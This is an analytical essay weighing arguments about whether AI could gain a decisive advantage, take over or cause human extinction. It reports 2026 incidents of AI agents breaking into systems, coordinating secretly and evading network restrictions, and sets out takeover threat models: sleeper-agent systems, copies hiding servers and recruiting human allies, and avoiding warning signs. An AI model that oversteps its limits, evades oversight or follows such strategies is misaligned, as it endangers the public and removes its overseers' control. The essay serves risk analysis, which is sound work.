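Suppose a company is six months ahead because it has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find 200 ideas a year. If AI makes everyone ten times faster, the rivals find 2,000 ideas a year and match the company's 100 in about 18 days. The lead is still only six months of progress at the old pace. To stay six months ahead, the company would need 1,000 secret ideas.

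Kokotajlo had treated the six-month lead as fixed while progress sped up. That would be right if every project relied entirely on its own secret discoveries, because the leader's discoveries would speed up first and its stock of secrets would grow with its pace. He compares this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart.

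If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration speeds up its rivals too. The leader's technology gets slightly further ahead of theirs, but most of its lead, measured in time, disappears. Kokotajlo concluded that this effect makes a decisive advantage unlikely when many projects share in the takeoff. But he thought a company doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain one.

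The protection therefore depends on how much AI companies share and how evenly research is divided among them. Half of Field and colleagues' interviewees with a clear view expected the leading company to reserve AI that can do AI research for its own use. If it did, and research feedback were strong, its progress would depend less on public ideas.

Kokotajlo's correction makes the sceptics' position more plausible, but not plausible enough. Even if we cut his 30% to 3%, that is still about seven times the 0.44% that the earlier calculation allows. His figure applies only to futures with very fast growth, which the sceptics think unlikely. But then they are relying on growth staying slow, rather than on competition preventing domination during a takeoff.

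### Small forces that conquered large empires

Later in the same series of essays, Kokotajlo used three conquests to argue that a takeover may not need a lead of decades. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the capital of the Aztec Empire fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Between 1507 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque seized Hormuz, Goa and Malacca for Portugal, some of the most important ports in the Indian Ocean trade. He had little more than a thousand men when he took Malacca, a rich city with many cannon.

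Historians would object that weapons and cunning explain only part of these victories. Smallpox killed a large share of the Aztec capital's population in 1520, before the final siege. An epidemic had probably killed an earlier Inca emperor, setting off a civil war that had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. Afonso had no comparable help from disease, because people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. His conquests were also more modest. He took ports that he could supply and defend by sea, and failed to take Aden in 1513.

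All three also depended on local allies. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities fought beside Cortés because they hated Aztec rule. This makes the Spanish force look less impressive, but it isn't very reassuring about AI, because an AI system could also win human allies by offering each of them something they wanted, such as victory over a rival. People who accepted might not foresee how much power they were giving away.

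A better objection is that famous conquests are a biased sample. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, with much the same weapons as Cortés, and only four of them survived. If most such attempts failed, the successes show that a small force can conquer an empire but not that it is likely to. An AI system that expected to lose might wait, whereas many explorers didn't, but waiting would give its rivals time to improve.

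The conquered peoples knew almost nothing about the invaders' weapons, aims or past conduct. People in a slow takeoff would have used AI for years and would have other AI systems to advise them. The precedents therefore apply better to an AI system that has found a new method of attack than to one that is slightly better at everything.

### When no single system dominates

Kokotajlo says that any of the great powers of 1910 could have conquered most of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers hadn't resisted. Their rivalry stopped any one of them from dominating the world, but a handful of countries still divided much of it among themselves, so the rivalry did little for the people they ruled. Competition between AI systems could similarly prevent any one system from gaining a decisive advantage without protecting humanity.

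Decisive advantage may also be too high a standard for judging the risk. In a 2018 book chapter, the researcher Kaj Sotala proposed the term "major strategic advantage" for having enough technology and other strengths to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning a disaster that kills ten million people or more. An AI system with this advantage might still be unable to rule the world, or even to survive the conflict it started. Several systems could have it at once, just as several countries today could each start a devastating nuclear war though none can conquer the others.

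A slow takeoff does little to prevent this. It keeps systems close together in capability, but they all become more dangerous every year. Someone estimating only the risk of extinction can accept Sotala's point, but must then explain why a system able to kill ten million people could not kill far more.

#### Would other AI systems defend people?

Alexander's case for optimism depends on the intermediate systems being on humanity's side. He also considers the possibility that some of them are "sleeper agents", which behave well only because misbehaving would get them shut down or retrained. If people asked such systems for help with alignment, the systems would offer solutions that looked convincing but didn't work. If people relied on them for defence against a more dangerous AI, they could side with that AI instead.

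Much depends on whether the systems would fail together. Suppose people rely on ten AI systems to watch a more capable one, and each of the ten has a 30% chance of secretly working against the people relying on it. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten are disloyal is about 1 in 170,000. If companies trained them so similarly that either all of them are disloyal or none are, it is 30%. The number of competing systems is therefore a poor measure of safety, especially if many are copies of one model.

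Disloyal systems might also fail to cooperate with one another. Alexander imagines a baking robot that secretly wants to fill the world with sugar crystals and a cooking robot that wants protein crystals. They could join forces against people, but either could offer to betray the other for a reward. He thinks humans, with their mixed aims and large economy, might make better partners than another single-minded machine. Planning a revolt would also take a lot of communication, which people could notice. He worries more about hundreds of millions of copies of a single system that exchange messages far faster than anyone could follow.

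An incident in July 2026 suggests that people may be slow to notice what AI agents are doing. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

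METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, so the incident didn't resemble a revolt. All the agents belonged to one company, which makes the incident weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate. But it shows that AI agents can already coordinate in large numbers without their developer noticing in time. It also shows that they leave records investigators can read afterwards, though these would help only if people survived an attack and could still act on what they learned.

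### Would people use the warning time?

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. The psychologist Steven Pinker has given an even shorter answer to the threat of an all-powerful malevolent computer, which is not to build one. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this kind of reasoning the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. They reconstruct it as follows:

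1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building the AI, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down when it becomes dangerous.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

The conclusion is that people can prevent an existential catastrophe by making the right decisions along the way. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence would help much. A superintelligent system could use the digital routes to money and weapons described earlier, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to turn it off. It might also make itself so important to power grids or banks that shutting it down would do great damage.

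This criticism is most convincing if superintelligence appears suddenly among people who have nothing comparable. In a slow takeoff, defenders could use slightly weaker AI systems to search for hidden copies and repair security flaws. Each new system would also have to escape safeguards built with the help of the previous one. So if the defenders' systems are trustworthy, the later checkpoints may offer more protection than Swoboda and colleagues allow.

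They find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but think it requires two things that may not happen. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, but AI models sometimes gain abilities their developers didn't predict. Then all developers would have to hold back, even though each could profit by continuing. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI, but no leading AI company joined.

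Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that people could prevent a catastrophe. A low estimate of the risk is justified only if they probably will, but the same commercial or military rivalry could make them fail at one checkpoint after another.

#### Small steps can hide a large danger

A gradual danger may be harder to stop than a sudden one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares a fast takeoff to the first atomic bomb test. Physicists had one clear moment of danger to prepare for, so they considered beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a slow takeoff, researchers might take each small step without carefully evaluating it, because no step looks much more dangerous than the last.

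Belief in a slow takeoff could also weaken the response to it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* finds a stronger case than expected for the idea that humanity would be safest if AGI came soon but gradually, and treats that idea as important to OpenAI's thinking. Right or wrong, the idea gives a company that believes it a reason to keep building now.

Legislation is slow as well. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, with many of its requirements taking effect later. In Davidson's forecast, AI would take about as long to go from being able to do a fifth of human work to all of it. Governments can act much faster in an emergency, as they did during the COVID pandemic, but they first have to agree that the situation is an emergency.

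#### The record of 2026

Developers responded to the incidents of 2026, which were warnings from AI that was still far from dominating anything. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, paused its riskier training for several weeks.

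On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Giving up a planned product is a real sacrifice, so these responses can't all be publicity.

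They were also voluntary, mostly short, and limited to one company at a time. Six days after OpenAI resumed its largest training run, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the company's own safety rules. In late September, US President Donald Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. A few days later, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force.

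Close competition also gives developers a reason not to pause. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A slow takeoff with many companies close together makes it harder for any of them to dominate the world, but companies with a policy like this are also less likely to stop when something goes wrong.

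People might respond more strongly as the danger grows. No one died in these incidents, and Alexander observes that during the pandemic people switched very quickly from reacting too little to reacting too much. A disaster that killed thousands could produce laws that seem impossible today. But an AI system waiting for a good opportunity would try to avoid giving such a warning, so the failures people see may come mainly from systems that are not careful enough to hide them.

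Kokotajlo now argues for deliberately slowing takeoff. According to the legal and policy publication Lawfare, he and many co-authors have published "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence. Under the plan, the United States and China would make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that neither feels it has to race. This could lengthen the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. But a low estimate of extinction risk based on the plan would depend on rival governments cooperating for many years, rather than on AI being slow to become powerful.

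## Could AI destroy humanity without superintelligence?

Delaying superintelligence protects people only if weaker AI can't destroy them. The gap argument assumes this in its second premise, that extinction requires a decisive advantage. Even if it were certain that no system would gain such an advantage by 2100, the sceptics' estimates would allow at most a 0.12% chance of catastrophe from all other routes combined.

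### An army of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks AI could defeat humanity through numbers alone. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he asks what would happen if AI systems about as capable as people worked together to overthrow humanity. He leaves their motives for later posts.

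Training an AI system takes an enormous amount of computing, but a company has to do it only once. Afterwards it still has the chips and can use them to run copies:

copies working for a year = operations used in training / (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and running it takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. With the same amount of computation it used for training, the company could run roughly 300 million copies for a year (about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds). That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. He thinks the number of copies could soon reach billions, because they could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

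Recent training runs are much smaller than the one Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The table shows what happens if a run of that size produces human-level AI. It also varies the computing power needed to run a copy, because Karnofsky's figure was a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report.

| Operations used in training | Operations per second for one copy | Copies that could work for a year |
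|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 10¹³ | 1.6 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 16,000 |

The size of the training run matters most, because using the smaller run reduces the number of copies 2,000-fold. With that run and Karnofsky's estimate of the computing needed to run each copy, there would be about as many copies as Google has employees. Even if the largest runs of 2026 were ten times the size of Grok 4's, there would be only 1.6 million copies. So if human-level AI takes less computing to train than Karnofsky assumed, it may come sooner, but it will start with far fewer copies.

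A rougher calculation gives a similar number without assuming a model size. Language models read and write text in tokens, short pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computing as producing one, so the computing used for training could produce about three times as many tokens as the model trained on. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which implies a little over 100 trillion tokens of output. That is enough to run about 340,000 copies continuously for a year at ten tokens a second each. But nobody knows how many tokens it takes to do a person's job, and if it takes 100 a second, the number falls to 34,000.

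These smaller populations could grow quickly. If a company's computing power grew 3.3 times a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the whole world, 160,000 copies would become 300 million in a little over six years. If the computing power needed to run each copy also fell by two-thirds every year, it would take just over three years.

### What copying adds

A copy that never sleeps works more than four times as many hours in a year as a person with a full-time job. If the chips allow it, the company could also run 1,600 copies at 100 times human speed instead of 160,000 at human speed. Each fast copy would do a year's thinking in under four days, which helps when each step of a plan depends on the one before. When one copy learns a skill, the company can give that skill to all the others, whereas every new surgeon has to train for years.

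Copies of one AI system may also find it easier to act together than people do. A general plotting a coup has to find officers who share his aims and won't betray him. If the copies share a goal, they don't have this problem, though they still have to communicate without anyone noticing.

Karnofsky expects the copies to behave well until they have property and servers that people can't easily shut down, so switching off the computers might not stop them. Human allies they recruit could rent these in their own names, or the copies could take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. He expects some warning signs, but points out that in civil wars and revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. Running only a few human-level systems wouldn't remove the danger either, because the world would still have many chips able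 to run more copies, and a single system that escaped could multiply.

If the copies defeated humanity, they would have had a decisive advantage as a group, even though none of them was superintelligent. Karnofsky's argument therefore challenges the third premise, that no AI system will gain such an advantage, as much as the second. Someone who relies on the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence also has to explain why hundreds of millions of human-level systems couldn't gain that advantage together.

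### Why human-level AI might fail

Plenty of people have wanted to rule the world, and human intelligence has never been enough to do it. A computational physicist who writes about AI risk starts from this point in a "bullseye framework". It pictures AI development as a race towards two targets. Developers are trying to reach AI that doesn't want to kill or enslave everyone before anybody reaches AI that could. There are four possible results:

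| | Unable to take over | Able to take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't want to** | Flawed tool | Friendly superman |
| **Wants to** | Warning shot | Human extinction |

The usual argument that AI will destroy humanity is mostly about AI's goals. The physicist thinks AI's abilities deserve as much attention, and expects that for a long time AI will be a flawed tool or cause incidents that warn people of the danger.

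All complex software has bugs, and all people have mental flaws, so human-level AI will probably have both. Developers will fix the faults that affect its ordinary work, but they have no reason to make it good at conquering the planet. Bobby Fischer was one of the greatest chess players in history even though he believed wild conspiracy theories. An AI system could similarly be brilliant at its job but badly wrong about how a government would react to an attack.

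More copies don't help with this kind of mistake. A thousand generals with different training might notice a flaw in a plan that a thousand copies of one general would probably all miss. Copies of an AI can check each other for random slips, but if they all wrongly believe that the police can't trace a payment, they will all approve it.

A takeover would also involve many steps that nobody can work out in advance. If a plan has five such steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the whole plan works about 3% of the time. The AI system could improve its chances by experimenting, but experiments take time and people might notice them. If it raised its chance at each step to 90%, the plan would work 59% of the time, so its chance of success depends heavily on how much it can practise in secret.

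During the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, people would own the power stations, the laboratories and the weapons. They could inspect or delete the AI, and they could fight without electricity or the internet, which the AI would need. The side with far more resources usually wins a short fight, even against a cleverer opponent, although the cleverer side usually wins a long competition.

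The physicist also doubts that a single general system will be the best at everything. A triathlon winner would lose to a relay team of a champion swimmer, a champion cyclist and a champion runner. Companies may similarly combine many specialised AI systems under a manager that isn't especially clever. If the manager turned against people, they could replace it and keep the specialised systems.

Critics reply that general-purpose models have so far improved at almost everything together. They add that companies will want AI that can plan strategy, persuade people, secure computer networks and run large organisations, and that a takeover requires the same skills. An AI system that had learned these skills for commercial work wouldn't need separate training for a takeover.

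#### How much a failed attempt helps

An AI system with dangerous goals might have to rebel before it was strong enough to win. If it expected its developers to replace it next year with a better system that had different goals, it might prefer a 10% chance of success now to no chance later. The physicist therefore expects some AI systems to rebel too early. Each failed rebellion would frighten people into better monitoring and more safety research, and enough failures could lead governments to ban the technology.

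Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt by AI to destroy humanity has a 10% chance of success. If people learned nothing from the failures, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds would be 88%. If every failure led to precautions that halved the next attempt's chance, the total would stay below 19%, however many attempts followed. Learning from failures therefore greatly reduces the total risk, but it can't reduce the risk from the first attempt, which accounts for more than half of what remains. The total can be as low as the sceptics think only if the first attempt is almost certain to fail.

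In 2026, AI agents entered real organisations' systems without authorisation. These incidents make the early steps of a takeover more believable, but they don't show that AI could keep control once people tried to stop it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that year's International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning by themselves over long periods, hiding what they do, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

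Most of these objections are strongest when human-level AI first arrives, with few copies running and people still in charge of nearly everything. They would be weaker ten years later if billions of copies managed companies, wrote most software and operated robots. The case against a takeover by human-level AI therefore depends partly on how long AI stays at that level and how much people hand over to it in the meantime.

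### Losing control without a fight

People might hand over so much to AI that it never needs to attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger from AI that is better or cheaper than people at almost every job. This danger doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, a secret plan or a single dominant system.

Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though it is less visible, that these institutions can't function without people. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make things people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which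 has given even some dictatorships a reason to educate their citizens.

If AI does the work, these reasons weaken. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that will use AI instead. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Culture also loses a safeguard against ideologies that destroy their followers. Such ideologies have usually died out with the people who held them, but one that AI systems spread among themselves could survive without human followers.

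Each change also makes the others harder to resist. Voters could ask their government to protect human jobs, but companies that had replaced their workers would have more money to spend on lobbying and changing public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. Making each AI system do what its owner wants wouldn't be enough, because the owners would still face pressure to replace people.

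They distinguish two ways this could end. In "relative disempowerment", people may be rich but no longer decide much. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of it falls to 1%. They would have ten times as much as before, but AI systems would direct the other 99%. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Farmland wouldn't grow a thousandfold with the economy, so people could afford endless entertainment but not enough food.

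#### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that this story shows people barely resisting. He says the feedback in such scenarios only makes things worse, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

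His objection makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but he still doesn't expect a peaceful future. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who fear a collapse withdraw their money and so cause it.

People's power to resist would shrink as AI took over their work, so the timing of any resistance matters. Truck drivers can stop a country's food deliveries today by going on strike, but they could not once AI drove the trucks. Voters could still elect a government that restricts AI, but they might have to do so while the economy was booming and few people felt threatened.

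In Matthew Barnett's fairly optimistic scenario, people give up control without feeling that anything has gone wrong. Despite the laws and safety spending described earlier, most AI systems end up with goals that are slightly wrong but not murderous. Competition then pushes people to use AI for almost every job, including management, until AI effectively runs the world. Wages fall almost to zero, but people retire on generous welfare payments, and most are better off than in 2023. Barnett considered this the most likely future. He thought extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods, was more likely than a sudden takeover that kills everyone.

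A ceiling on AI ability just above the human level wouldn't prevent this. AI would only need to be a little better or cheaper than people to replace them, and a long gap before superintelligence would give companies and governments more time to make the change. But this process seems unlikely to cause extinction by 2100. People would first have to lose their jobs, then their political influence, and then their access to food and energy, and at each stage some would probably keep enough land or wealth to survive.

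### People who use AI to kill

People could also do harm with AI that they still control. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes several ways AI could cause or worsen a war. AI could speed up weapons development and make rivals feel that whoever falls behind loses everything. It could also lead to weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. Automated military systems could escalate a conflict that nobody wanted, by miscalculating or by weakening nuclear deterrence.

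These kinds of misuse don't require an AI system that could defeat humanity by itself. The people misusing it supply the motive, the money and often the laboratories or armies, so the AI only has to provide what they lack. A long gap between human-level AI and superintelligence therefore offers little protection. Defenders can use AI too, but whether that is enough depends on the weapon, because a fraudulent email is easier to block than a missile.

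The FRI sceptics' median estimate for extinction through human misuse of AI by 2100 was 0.03%, half the sum of their medians for the three causes of extinction. The concerned group's median was higher, at 0.5%, but that was only about 3% of its total. Certainty that AI will never rebel would therefore remove only about half of the sceptics' total estimate.

This may also explain what kind of evidence the sceptics wanted. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the questions whose answers were most likely to change the sceptics' minds were often about new lethal technologies or AI seeking power in harmful ways, while those most likely to change the concerned group's minds were more often about alignment.

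The sceptics' misuse figure is low partly because very few people want to kill everyone, including themselves. Terrorists usually want some group to survive and win, and governments want to stay in power. War is more worrying because it could kill enormous numbers of people without anyone intending to, though even then some people would probably survive.

### Could AI kill everyone?

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined how hard it would be for AI to kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely spread.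 They then tried to disprove that hypothesis.

It asked only whether AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try. The collapse of civilisation didn't count if anyone survived who could rebuild the population, and Vermeer says a few thousand people might be enough. The team looked at three dangers:

- **Nuclear war.** Launching every warhead in the world would be a catastrophe but probably wouldn't kill everyone. There aren't enough warheads to reach all the people or contaminate all the farmland, and the smoke would block less sunlight than the debris from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.
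- **Disease.** The team considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. But even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves, so AI would have to find another way to reach them.
- **Climate change.** Faster warming from carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. Much stronger industrial greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but AI would have to organise their production on a huge scale without anyone stopping it.

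Vermeer concludes that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. The last requirement matters because killing scattered survivors could take years, with no human workers to repair the machines.

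The RAND team thought someone could plausibly build AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the full report found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself. It could still do great damage if people programmed it to, connected it to critical systems and let it make the decisions.

#### What the study leaves out

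The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of such risks, objected in a reply called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the team considered only three methods, while a superintelligent system might find others that people can't imagine. This objection is serious for any estimate of the risk from superintelligence, but it matters less for human-level AI, because human experts should be fairly good at imagining what such a system could do.

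The Observatory also argues that AI wouldn't start by killing everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, so killing roughly one person in 8,000 was enough. An AI system that gained control in a similar way could later cause extinction by any method, taking as much time as it needed.

The comparison leaves out much of what happened. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands before the bombing, and other countries freed the Netherlands five years later. A country can also surrender because it expects most of its people to live, and people might resist much harder if they thought AI would kill them. But AI could promise to spare everyone who cooperated, and if it took control of the whole world, nobody outside could free humanity.

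### Why extinction can be unlikely when lasting harm isn't

Killing everyone, including people hiding on remote islands, would be much harder for AI than taking control from humanity. Someone can therefore think extinction very unlikely by 2100 and disempowerment quite likely. That person would give a low answer to FRI's question about existential catastrophe and a high one under Carlsmith's broader definition, which also counts a permanent loss of control.

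The RAND study can support a low estimate, but it can't show how low the estimate should be. Vermeer and his colleagues doubt the value of the usual forecasts, which often fall between 0 and 10%, and they give no probability of their own. A scenario that is "immensely challenging" could have a 1% or a 0.01% chance of success.

Extinction might remain unlikely even after people lost control. AI would need human workers until robots could replace them, and it might have no reason to kill people. The physicist asks why an AI system that was indifferent to people would bother to destroy the Sentinelese, a small isolated people on an island in the Indian Ocean. Critics answer that people have driven many species to extinction without hating them, by taking the land they lived on. An AI system might also see survivors as a threat if they could build a rival to it.

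AI might need human workers for only a few decades. After that, people's survival would depend on whether AI had a reason to leave them enough land and energy to live on. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that people permanently lose control of their future in 2070, and that the chance of extinction is then 0.02% a year. If they did lose control, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 0.6%. That makes 0.12% overall, which matches the sceptics' estimate. Over a thousand years, the chance would be about 18% if they lost control, or 3.6% overall. Someone with these beliefs could honestly report a 0.12% risk of extinction by 2100 while also believing there is a 20% chance that people will have permanently lost control by then.
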